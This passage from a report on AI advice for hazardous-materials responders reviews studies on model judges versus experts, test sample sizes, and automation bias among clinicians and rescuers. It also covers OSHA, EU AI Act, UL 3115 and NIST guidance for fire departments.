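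*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between model judges and experts of 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 medical studies, with a median of 0.69. Three of the five police correlations are below that range. Experts also disagree with one another, which may partly explain the low correlations.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to use a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health. Their reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect consistency. By a standard formula, even at the highest of these values, a flawless judge's ratings would be expected to correlate at only about √0.295, or 0.54, with those of one such psychiatrist. That is close to the best result in the police study. Without knowing how well the police experts agreed with each other, we can't tell how much of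 the mismatch between them and the model grader was due to the model.

### When both graders miss the same danger

Suppose one of the 94 answers that both graders passed tells a crew to put water on burning sodium peroxide. Because both graders missed the danger, the answer counts as an agreement. If only the expert had caught it, raw agreement would have fallen from 96% to 95% and kappa from 0.48 to 0.42. All these measures compare the graders with each other, so they can't detect a mistake that both make. Detecting one requires test items with known dangers, such as HandsOnAid's hidden controls.

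Graders often share mistakes because they work from the same incomplete information. In one part of Ghafouri's experiment, the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 records in which an AI agent ordered a treatment or test without first making a required laboratory check. A hazmat judge given only a distance has the same problem, because the distance doesn't show whether the model checked the container or guessed it.

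More model judges do not necessarily help. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed half of the last message from medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the gap or ask a question. Four model judges and two independent clinicians assessed 50 of the replies. The clinicians agreed with each other on 74% of them, with a kappa of 0.47. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, who rejected 24 replies. The judges unanimously approved eight of those 24.

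Afrasyab's comparison is limited because the other clinician was more lenient and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely. But hazmat callers often leave the same kind of gap, omitting the container or the wind. In the study, GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

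Some model judges make the opposite mistake and flag safe answers as unsafe. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge flagged all eight answers that most clinicians considered unsafe, out of a set of 120. But it flagged about 53 answers in total (44%), and only 15% of those warnings were correct. Such a judge is useful for screening if experts have time to read every flagged answer.

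Agreement can also depend on who wrote the answers. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a model judge could stand in for an expert in grading German legal reasoning. The judge passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by models. Developers should therefore check a judge on the kind of answers it will grade.

### Five jobs for an expert

| Expert's job | Main cost | Blind spot |
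|---|---|---|
| Writing reference answers | Long, repetitive work | Situations nobody wrote about |
| Designing the rubric | Learning how the judge will use it | Dangers nobody listed |
| Grading blind | Reading every answer in the sample | Errors the graders share |
| Reviewing disputed cases | Fairly low | Dangerous answers that every grader passes |
| Approving each answer before release | An expert on duty for every question | Errors a hurried expert accepts |

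In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed three university developers for 12 weeks as they built a chatbot that advises teachers. The study covers a single project in a field where a bad answer seldom injures anyone, but it shows in detail how plans for expert review can shrink.

The developers wanted to record real consultations as references, but recording could have damaged the teachers' trust. Instead, 18 teaching experts typed replies to a simulated teacher, producing more than 130 conversations. One expert managed only two or three at a time before the questions became repetitive. The developers then generated artificial conversations to expand the set to 1,000 for training, and did not check these directly. Artificial variations on a few hazmat incidents could repeat the mistakes in the originals,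 though a hazmat team would be similarly tempted to generate them.

Designing the rubric took less of the experts' time. The developers held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. Several participants struggled to remember that they were there to improve the judge's criteria, not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording affected the judge's scores, so they made only minor edits. They asked for the criteria in advance and for live testing, both of which seem easy to provide.

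A clear rubric can be worth that effort. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of missing medical facts without a written rubric, the models' kappa was 0.18. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric, but they also graded a different set of facts.

The developers also asked experts to grade answers, but soon gave up because reading whole conversations and justifying each score was too tedious. They graded the answers themselves and used a model judge whose scores could change with its prompt. Their technical lead suggested that a criterion might be unimportant if most scores on it were perfect. Dropping such a criterion makes sense when comparing two models, but it could remove a check for a rare, deadly instruction.

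Expert graders should work separately and should not know which system wrote each answer. The check of ChEmREF's judge showed that one reviewer is too few, but averaging several reviewers' scores can hide a real disagreement. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, some put immediate safety first, while others focused on keeping the patient engaged. If one hazmat expert scores advice to evacuate as 5 and another scores it as 1, the average of 3 reflects neither opinion, so the experts should discuss the case instead.

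Reviewing only disputed cases saves time and can improve the rubric. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) rewrote its checklist using such disputes, and agreement between people and models increased. In Afrasyab's sample, the four judges disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies. An expert who read only those 13 would have missed the eight replies that all four judges approved but the stricter clinician rejected, which is another reason to add a random sample of the rest.

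Having a person approve every answer looks like the safest option, but it takes time. In *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in one set of drafts from 63.6% to 7.8%. In another study it covers, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note.

But experts can approve drafts that contain errors when the drafts look finished. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment where 20 physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reported. Most participants had considered the drafts safe.

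For hazmat, approval suits written procedures better than advice at the scene, where even 4.5 minutes may be too long.

### How many answers experts must review

If experts find no dangerous answer in a test, the model may still give some. Suppose its true rate of dangerous answers is p. The chance that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

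(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article and applies it to tests of AI models.

| Answers reviewed, none dangerous | Highest plausible rate of dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| 41 (as many as in the HandsOnAid test) | 7% |
| 75 (as many as in the police test) | 4% |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
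| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

A perfect result on 41 questions is therefore weak evidence of safety. A model that gave a dangerous answer once in 100 questions would pass such a test about two times in three. About 3,000 answers, none of them dangerous, are needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 4.5 minutes each, one expert would need 225 hours to check them, or nearly six full-time weeks.

The number of answers needed rises if the experts find a dangerous one. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a less demanding target, takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. By the same method, one dangerous answer raises the number needed here from 3,000 to about 4,700. If experts miss a fifth of the dangerous answers, they need about 3,750 answers in which they find no danger, instead of 3,000.

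Similar questions also count for less than independent ones. Kaur approximates the loss by dividing the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. If 3,000 questions consist of 300 incidents in ten wordings each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The test is then worth only about 1,600 independent answers and supports a rate of roughly 1 in 500. Different wordings are still worth testing, but new incidents add more evidence.

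A model judge can reduce the number of answers experts need to read. Suppose it passes 2,800 of 3,000 answers. The experts could read the 200 it flagged and a random 299 of those it passed. If those 299 were all safe, the experts could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the passed answers were dangerous. The judge could still have missed up to about 28 dangerous answers, so this check can't show that the rate of dangerous answers is as low as 1 in 1,000.

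A true rate of 1 in 1,000 is still an average over all the questions in the test. If one question in 1,000 is about burning sodium peroxide and the model always recommends water for it, the average looks good, but every crew that asks about that fire gets dangerous advice. Experts should therefore test each known danger separately, with enough questions to detect a model that usually gets it wrong.

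## A search-and-rescue experiment on following a model's guidance

Scoring a model's answers does not show how people use them. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, June 2026) reports what 13 people did, and where they looked, while a language model guided them through a simulated rescue. With the model, they scored more points and rescued more victims per move, but the total number of victims they saved did not rise significantly.

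### A rescue game with a model on the radio

The participants came from Oklahoma State University and needed only basic computer skills. They navigated a grid of rooms, locked doors and fire, and could see only nearby squares. Victims appeared as T-shapes, and slightly lopsided Ts were decoys. Participants earned 10 points for rescuing a living victim, but lost 10 for picking up a decoy and 20 for picking up a dead victim.

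Victims lost health with every move the player made, and lost it faster near fire. Players could see victims' health only by pressing a key to ask for help, which showed everyone's health for five seconds and brought up a short message from the model about where to go next. Each person played three 15-minute trials in random order, two with the model and one without, while an eye tracker below the monitor recorded their gaze.

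| Measure | Change with the model | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims rescued per move | +0.02 | Yes |
| Points | +267 | Yes |
| Victims saved | About +4% | No |
| Looking time on the game | −0.18 | Yes |
| Looking time on the chat | +0.09 | Yes |
| Variation in pupil size, a sign of mental effort | +0.12 | Yes |

There were so few players that, by a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 31% fewer victims saved to 55% more. The extra points must have come mostly from avoiding penalties, since each rescue earned only 10. A player would gain about 267 points by leaving 13 dead victims alone, which is much easier when the screen shows who is dead.

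It is unclear how much the language model contributed, because the same key also displayed the victims' health, and an ordinary program had already worked out which victims the player could reach in time. A trial that showed the health figures without any message would have separated the effect of the message from that of the figures. Slow reading also mattered less in the game than it would in a real emergency. Victims lost health with each move, not with each second, so a player who stopped to read only used up some of the 15-minute limit, whereas a gas cloud keeps spreading while a commander reads.

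Oveisi and Manjunatha divided the players into "experts" and "novices" using two attention tests, which measured how well they tracked moving objects and spotted a T, not their rescue experience. If the looking times are shares of the total and novices are the baseline, the model reduced the time spent looking at the game by about 18 percentage points for novices and 7 for experts. Experts also scanned the screen more actively. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that experts kept checking the guidance against the scene, while novices relied on it passively.

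That is plausible, but the experiment did not include wrong guidance, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have caught a mistake. The experts may have been looking at the game simply to steer. The shift in attention is still a concern for hazmat work, because a responder reading a screen is not watching the cloud or the wind.

### Why people accept wrong advice

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias can lead people both to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A crew could stand too close to a hazard because the model gave too short a distance, or forget about runoff because the model did not mention it.

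An incident commander who is handling a rescue, an evacuation and the radio has little attention left for checking a model's guidance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load.

People in a hurry also tend to stick with whatever came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments on this. With less time, people who saw an AI prediction at the start were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong, and people who first decided for themselves were less likely to change their minds after seeing the AI's advice. A commander in a hurry may therefore find it hard to drop a wrong distance if it was the first one they had.

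Time pressure does not always make people give in to wrong advice more often, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment after seeing wrong AI advice. That rate was the same with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger under pressure. The 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice.

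Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters first gave ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in a clinic.

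It also matters whether the reader can see where the advice comes from. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on an image at a glance, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors find cancers but did not improve their diagnostic reasoning in the one randomised trial the review found. No one has tested this explanation directly. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones, possibly because they were hard to verify.

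For a hazmat crew, this is another reason to display the Guidebook's own table row instead of a bare distance.

### Wrong advice in acute care

The nearest evidence for hazmat comes from acute medicine, where researchers have deliberately shown clinicians wrong AI advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI was a prediction model that scored three possible causes, not a language model. When its predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without seeing them and 50% of the time after seeing them. The drop was 10 percentage points for physicians and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training, but the study was too small to formally test the difference between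 the groups.

One remedy is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. When Jabbour and colleagues replaced those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", accuracy recovered only to 55%. Clinicians shown this message left out a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

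A hazmat model that gives a distance but no advice on breathing equipment could have the same effect. Telling the crew that the question is unanswered may not be enough. A safe default, such as wearing SCBA until a qualified person decides otherwise, would be harder to misunderstand.

Clinicians did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 physicians to choose drug and fluid doses for a mannequin with sepsis, then showed them a recommendation presented as an AI's. In 76 trials, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low, and the physicians stopped it 83% of the time. Including trials in which they asked a senior colleague for help raises the figure to 92%, leaving about six trials in which they did neither.

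The conditions made unsafe advice easier to catch, because the physicians had already settled on their own doses, the errors were extreme, and there was no time pressure. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, and too much suspicion means losing good advice. Eye tracking, which worked for half of them, showed that they looked longer at the unsafe advice but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have judged the advice mainly by what they already knew. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so someone experienced needs to be available. For a fire crew, that could be a hazmat officer or the telephone advice line.

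Mastrianni and colleagues added a time limit. Thirty-five trauma providers, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, listened to reports on injured children that lasted about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding on treatments such as a blood transfusion. Each provider could receive 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong, all in borderline cases. Even so, their decisions were more likely to be correct with the recommendations than without any AI support (odds ratio 1.8).

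In about a third of the decisions, the participant had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. It came late because the system waited for all the facts, so a faster model would not remove the delay, even one that answers within HandsOnAid's fifteen seconds. When a wrong recommendation appeared, participants who already had a correct answer switched in only 2 of 31 cases, while those who had not yet answered got it wrong in 6 of 12. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a commander should decide on a first action before reading the model's answer, if there is time.

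Training people to evaluate AI output may not stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered this skill. They could consult ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. Those who received its ordinary advice scored 84.9%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the course helped.

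A warning beside the advice did help in a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians who saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Three language models produced the ratings, so the light could be green for an error that all three missed.

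These were all simulations, whereas *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes real use in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful recommendations from the model in 115, and in 67 of those, the recommendation reached the final record. In 118 other records, using the model removed a risk that was in the clinician's first notes. The model may therefore have done more good than harm overall, but clinicians let through more than half of its harmful advice.

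### When the technology fails

A crew that depends on a model also needs to be able to work without it. For *Over-reliant and underprepared*, Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) interviewed eight senior officials from US fire departments, ambulance services and emergency management agencies. They asked the officials how their agencies would cope with a terrorist attack accompanied by false emergency reports, a flood of fake 911 calls and radio jamming.

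All eight agencies had some plan for continuing to work when systems failed, and six officials described falling back on pen and paper. Most were confident they could handle short failures because they had been through them. Half had lost access to their staffing software when criminals attacked the company that supplied it. One recalled a natural disaster that knocked out most communications, after which crews went out and rescued the people they found.

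The agencies were less prepared for long failures, or for a failure during a major attack. Only one agency had practised handling a technology failure during an incident. Three officials said that newer front-line staff did not know the older methods. One described dispatchers switching to paper after an attack on their computer system, and doubted that any of them had worked with the old card system. Veterans who knew the older methods were retiring.

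The interviews recorded what eight officials believe would happen but did not test what their crews can do. No police agencies or small rural departments took part, and small rural departments may have fewer backups or rely less on technology. The interviews covered dispatch systems, radios and office software, not language models. But a language model could fail for the same reasons, and it would be another system that staff might forget how to work without.

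Connor and colleagues recommend keeping non-digital backups and training front-line staff to use them. For hazmat, the backup already exists as a printed book that crews can keep in the cab. Crews could fall out of practice with it once they have the model, so some drills should begin with the model switched off and the phone network down. The written plan should also specify who calls the advice line and how they will reach it if the phones fail.

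### Dependence or freed attention

McComb, the Michigan fire chief who warned about dependence on ChatGPT in 2025, worries that firefighters will carry office habits to the scene. McComb fears that a company officer used to letting AI do the hard thinking will stall on a key decision. Young firefighters who ask a chatbot instead of an officer would also miss what departments pass on through stories and mentoring. But McComb does not want a ban. The chief's own department uses AI to draft memos, summarise long reports and tidy up written accounts, though crews must still know the material themselves.

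FireRescue1's *AI is an assistant, not an automator* reports on a talk that technology executive Dan Chuparkoff gave at a fire service conference in August 2026. Chuparkoff argued that AI can take over routine reading and reporting, leaving people more time for judgment. Chuparkoff compared this to spending days as a teenager drawing parking spaces by hand, until an architect did the same job on a computer in about 90 seconds. Chuparkoff also called AI a "B-minus student" that gets worse as a situation gets stranger, and said that people should review its output more closely as the stakes rise.

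The two agree about the fireground but disagree about what happens to people who use AI for everything else. Some evidence supports each view.

The best support for McComb is a Polish study that Sánchez reviews. Nineteen experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. That is a worrying drop in a short time, but the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients could explain part of it. Officials interviewed by Connor and colleagues also describe skills disappearing once a computer took over the work. The wrong-advice studies concern a different part of McComb's warning, that users will believe a confident error, because they measure how people respond to advice when they receive it rather than what they forget over months.

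The strongest evidence for Chuparkoff's view is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which is also in Sánchez's review. AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Reading mammograms is a narrow task, and a radiologist can quickly check what the AI has flagged. The AI did not free up Oveisi and Manjunatha's players in the same way, because some of their attention moved from the scene to the chat.

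Which side is right may depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of documents, some of them unreliable, and write an essay defending a decision. With 10 minutes, people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, those who started without one did better and remembered more of what they had read.

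An officer writing a procedure has plenty of time, so the result supports drafting it first and then asking the model to criticise it, as Chuparkoff also recommends. The 10-minute result is encouraging for crews at the scene, but a wrong distance there is much more harmful than a weak argument in an essay. Zhi and colleagues also gave their participants the documents, while a crew may not even know what has leaked.

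A department could measure the loss of skill directly. Before introducing a model, it could have crews look up the distances for a chlorine leak in the printed Guidebook, and record their times and mistakes. Six months later, it could repeat the drill with the model switched off and compare the results with those of crews who never had the model.

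## Legal duties, product standards and fire department policies

US law establishes who is responsible for a precaution at a chemical release, whether the advice came from a book, a chemist or a chatbot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued the main rule in 1989, and it does not mention AI. Most AI-specific guidance is voluntary, still a proposal, or binding only in Europe or within a single department.

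### What OSHA requires at the scene

The OSHA rule 29 CFR 1910.120(q) covers employers whose staff respond to releases of hazardous substances. OSHA has no direct authority over city and county fire departments, but states that run their own OSHA-approved programmes apply the rule to public employees. In the other states, a matching Environmental Protection Agency rule, 40 CFR 311, covers them.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires an employer to have a written emergency response plan before anyone responds. The plan must cover, among other things, safe distances, protective equipment and decontamination. The most senior official at the scene is in charge. At first this is the senior officer on the first engine to arrive, who hands over command as more senior people arrive. The least experienced commander may therefore be in charge during the first minutes, when a quick answer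 from a model is most tempting.

The commander must identify the hazardous substances "to the extent possible", choose operations that suit them, and make sure that the protective equipment is also suitable. Crews in the danger area must work in groups of at least two, with backup standing by. OSHA's *CPL 02 02 073*, the agency's manual for its inspectors, gives the minimum as two people inside the area and two outside.

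The commander also appoints a safety official, who must understand the operations under way and look out for hazards. In a small response, the commander can do both jobs. A safety official who sees an imminent danger can change, suspend or stop the work and must tell the commander at once. This authority already covers bad instructions from a language model, because it applies whatever the source of the instruction.

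The breathing-apparatus rule is stricter than most of the others. Responders who face or might face an inhalation hazard must wear a positive-pressure self-contained breathing apparatus (SCBA), which keeps the air pressure in the mask slightly higher than outside. They can switch to lighter protection only when the commander has determined through air monitoring that it is safe. OSHA says they must keep the SCBA on if the commander can't monitor the air properly. A model's prediction that the gas has probably dispersed therefore can't justify taking it off.

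The rule also sets training for each role.

| Level | Minimum training | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | No set hours | Recognise a release and report it |
| Operations | 8 hours, or equivalent experience | Protect people from a safe distance without trying to stop the leak |
| Technician | 24 hours | Approach the leak and stop it |
| Hazardous materials specialist | 24 hours | Support technicians with more detailed knowledge of particular substances |
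| Incident commander | 24 hours | Take charge of the scene |

OSHA generally expects police officers to have awareness training. People at that level may keep others out from a safe, remote position, but they may not set the safe distances, because they know too little about exposure and explosions. An officer like the two who breathed in ammonia in Lake County could get a distance from a language model on a phone, but that would not change the officer's training level, and someone with operations training would still have to set the boundary. In practice, the first officer on the scene will hold people back at some distance. OSHA also expects awareness-level staff to understand how the Guidebook fits into their role, so they already have an approved source to consult.

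### Whether a model can count as a specialist

OSHA has a separate category, "specialist employees", for outside advisers who give the commander technical advice. They work with particular substances in their regular jobs and are trained in the hazards. A chlorine manufacturer's valve technician could be one, and so could a medical or environmental expert. They must receive training or demonstrate competency in their speciality every year. They may enter the danger area only if they are fully trained in the protective equipment and a hazmat technician or specialist goes with them.

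A good model should arguably have similar standing. It could take a competency test every year, or even every week. OSHA's inspection manual makes the commander responsible for using all available resources to identify the hazards, and the rule lists "use of any new technologies" among the things to address where appropriate. A commander with a reliable model at hand could therefore argue that it would be a mistake to ignore it.

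But the specialist category is for employees with regular job duties, and a model has no employer or job. Yearly testing also works only if the adviser stays the same between tests, and a developer may replace a model several times in a year. On a plain reading of the rule, a model's output therefore does not have the standing of a specialist's advice. It is closer to reference material, and the rule does not forbid a commander to consult it.

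OSHA instructs its inspectors to ask, after an incident, what the commander knew about the substances, how the commander knew it, and whether the information came from placards, labels, manifests or the plant. A commander who could cite only a chatbot would be in a weak position, but one who had read the placard and used a model to find the right reference page could cite both the placard and the page.

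A model's advice can also reach the commander through a person. If a shipper's chemist drafts advice with a model, checks it and passes it on, the advice is the chemist's. This arrangement depends on the chemist checking the draft carefully, and the clinicians in the experiments on wrong advice often let errors through.

The federal rule describes competence only briefly. NFPA 470, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for hazmat responders, goes into more detail. The association is a private body, so its standards are voluntary until a state or an employer adopts them. New Hampshire has built parts of NFPA 470 into firefighter certification. *Gap Analysis Firefighter 1001 to 1010* (2024), from the state's Division of Fire Standards and Training & Emergency Medical Services, confirms that firefighters there must still qualify at the hazmat operations level, including protective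 equipment and product control. Even where nobody has adopted a standard, a lawyer can use it in a negligence case as evidence of what a competent responder would have done.

Competence in this sense requires more than knowing the answers. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Hazardous Materials Officer and Hazardous Materials Safety Officer* (2024) is the student manual for a nine-day national course. A 50-question multiple-choice exam counts for a quarter of the grade, a team project in which students run a simulated incident counts for half, and a presentation counts for the rest. A model that answered all of ChEmREF's quiz questions correctly would have shown roughly the part of competence that the exam tests.

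### The EU AI Act and emergency calls

The European Union regulates some emergency AI directly. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk. According to RAYVN, a vendor that writes about emergency dispatch, point 5(d) of the annex covers three kinds of system:

- those that evaluate and classify emergency calls
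- those that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set their priority
- those that triage emergency patients

A model that gives a crew a safe distance from a leaking tanker does none of these things, so it appears to fall outside point 5(d). The tool that might have helped most in Lake County, one that reads a live call and flags a possible chemical release, would almost certainly fall inside. This is a little lopsided, because a false alarm from the call-reading tool only makes a dispatcher ask one extra question, but a wrong distance can put a crew in the gas. The list still has some logic, because callers can't know that a system has wrongly ranked them as low priority, while a trained crew can at least doubt what it reads.

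The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, not on how people use it, according to a summary of the European Commission's draft guidance (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). A firefighter who privately asks a general chatbot about a triage decision therefore does not turn it into a high-risk system. But a call centre that sets up the same chatbot to sort emergency calls could take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act.

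Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, because human involvement is one of the duties of a high-risk system. It is less clear how the rules apply to a product that both triages patients and displays hazmat pages. The draft guidance does not rule out treating the parts as separate systems if they really can be separated, so a vendor might be able to keep the hazmat part outside the rules.

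None of this is fully settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a section on emergency calls and dispatch. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 with no timetable for adopting it, and the guidelines will not be binding even after adoption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

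The high-risk duties have not started either. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The 2030 date matters mainly for systems already in service when the duties begin. A European dispatch centre that buys a call-sorting model this winter could use it for at least nine months before the duties apply.

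### What a UL 3115 certificate covers

A fire department that can't test a model itself may look for a certificate. UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products, published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025, according to Security Today's *UL Solutions Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Certification Services* (2025). UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a set of requirements that UL writes for its own certification work, not a standard that an outside committee has agreed on. It covers qualities such as robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy, security and freedom from bias.

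UL Solutions said in an interview that its AI assessment service consists entirely of document review, with no physical testing, although it had promised "testing and assessments" in its launch statement. Customers submit documents describing how they built and govern their systems. UL Solutions also emphasises continued monitoring and recertification, because AI systems change.

Document review can show that a developer has a procedure for catching wrong distances, but not that the model gives the right ones. A reviewer could approve every document about a hazmat assistant without anyone asking the assistant about a chlorine leak. The certificate would still be useful to a buyer, because a vendor with no written account of its data, known failures or update process would presumably struggle to get one. To check whether the model's answers are correct, the department would need its own questions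 with known answers.

In *AI can support the fire service — but only if safety leads*, Johnson and Marshall recommend UL 3115 to fire services as a useful reference point, though they acknowledge that it is not written specifically for the fire service. Both work for UL Solutions, which sells the certification, and both are former fire officers with about thirty years' experience. They value UL 3115 for the questions it raises about a system's intended use, where it needs human oversight, how its makers identify risks and what happens when something goes wrong.

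Their best argument concerns out-of-date advice. Researchers have studied dozens of large battery fires over the past decade, and guidance has changed quickly as a result. A model may give an early recommendation with no sign that a later one replaced it. An experienced officer might notice, but a new one probably would not. A model could also give a safety distance for chlorine from an old edition of the Guidebook.

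UL's certifications so far include a building-control platform made by Omniconn. According to UL Solutions, the platform manages energy use, coordinates fire and life-safety signals, and can start automated procedures. These functions are safety-related, but they are very different from writing instructions for a crew beside a leaking tank.

### Two proposals from 2026

NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and is now revising it. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) specifies that the actions under them are not a checklist. In June 2026, Smith and Falkenstein-Smith proposed a way for fire departments to apply the framework in *AI risk management*. Clint Smith is a volunteer firefighter and chief technology officer of an AI company, and Ryan Falkenstein-Smith works at NIST.

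Under the proposal, a department would first map how and where it will use a tool, including how far the tool acts on its own. It would then measure how often the tool fails and how serious the consequences are. To manage the risks, it would rank life-safety tasks as high, very important tasks that do not affect life safety as medium, and tasks that are merely beneficial as low. Governance means applying these steps consistently and testing the tool before use.

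Any precaution for a chemical leak would rank as high. But Smith and Falkenstein-Smith also suggest that scrutiny might be proportional to a tool's autonomy, and the two scales can give opposite rankings. A chatbot that only displays text has almost no autonomy, yet a crew that relies on a wrong distance from it could die. A department should therefore use the stricter ranking. The proposal also does not specify the number of test questions or the pass mark for high-ranked tasks, so two departments could follow it and accept very different error rates.

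The second proposal is to train the people who use the tools. *From prompting to performance* (Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues, August 2026) sets out four levels of AI training, modelled on the levels firefighters already know from hazmat work. A person's level depends on their tasks rather than their rank.

| Level | Example of what the person should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Recognise an answer that may be unreliable |
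| Operations | Check an answer for accuracy and document how AI was used |
| Specialist | Test a system against questions with known answers |
| Strategist | Decide whether to use AI for a task at all |

Brown and colleagues want users to be able to say "I verified this", never just "AI said this". This is a good rule, and the specialist's task in their proposal is close to what hazmat experts would have to do before a department trusted a model. But the main examples are office tasks, such as revising procedures and taking meeting notes. The proposal does not specify how long an operations-level user at a leak should spend checking an answer, or what to do if there is no time to check. Training alone may not be enough, since physicians in one trial followed planted errors despite taking a 20-hour AI course.

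A companion article by Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues, *The fire service needs an AI competency framework*, adds attitudes such as scepticism and accountability to the usual knowledge and skills. An instructor can test knowledge with a quiz, but to test scepticism they would need to plant wrong answers in a drill and see who objects.

A small group of people produced much of this work. Falkenstein-Smith helped write both proposals. David Little, one of Brown's co-authors, and Falkenstein-Smith also contributed to a NIST publication by Sampl, Smith and colleagues on AI in firefighters' electronic safety equipment. Several members of the group sit on the committees that could turn such ideas into standards, which gives the proposals a better chance of adoption. But because the same people are involved, the proposals' agreement with one another is not much independent support.

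### Castle Rock's policy

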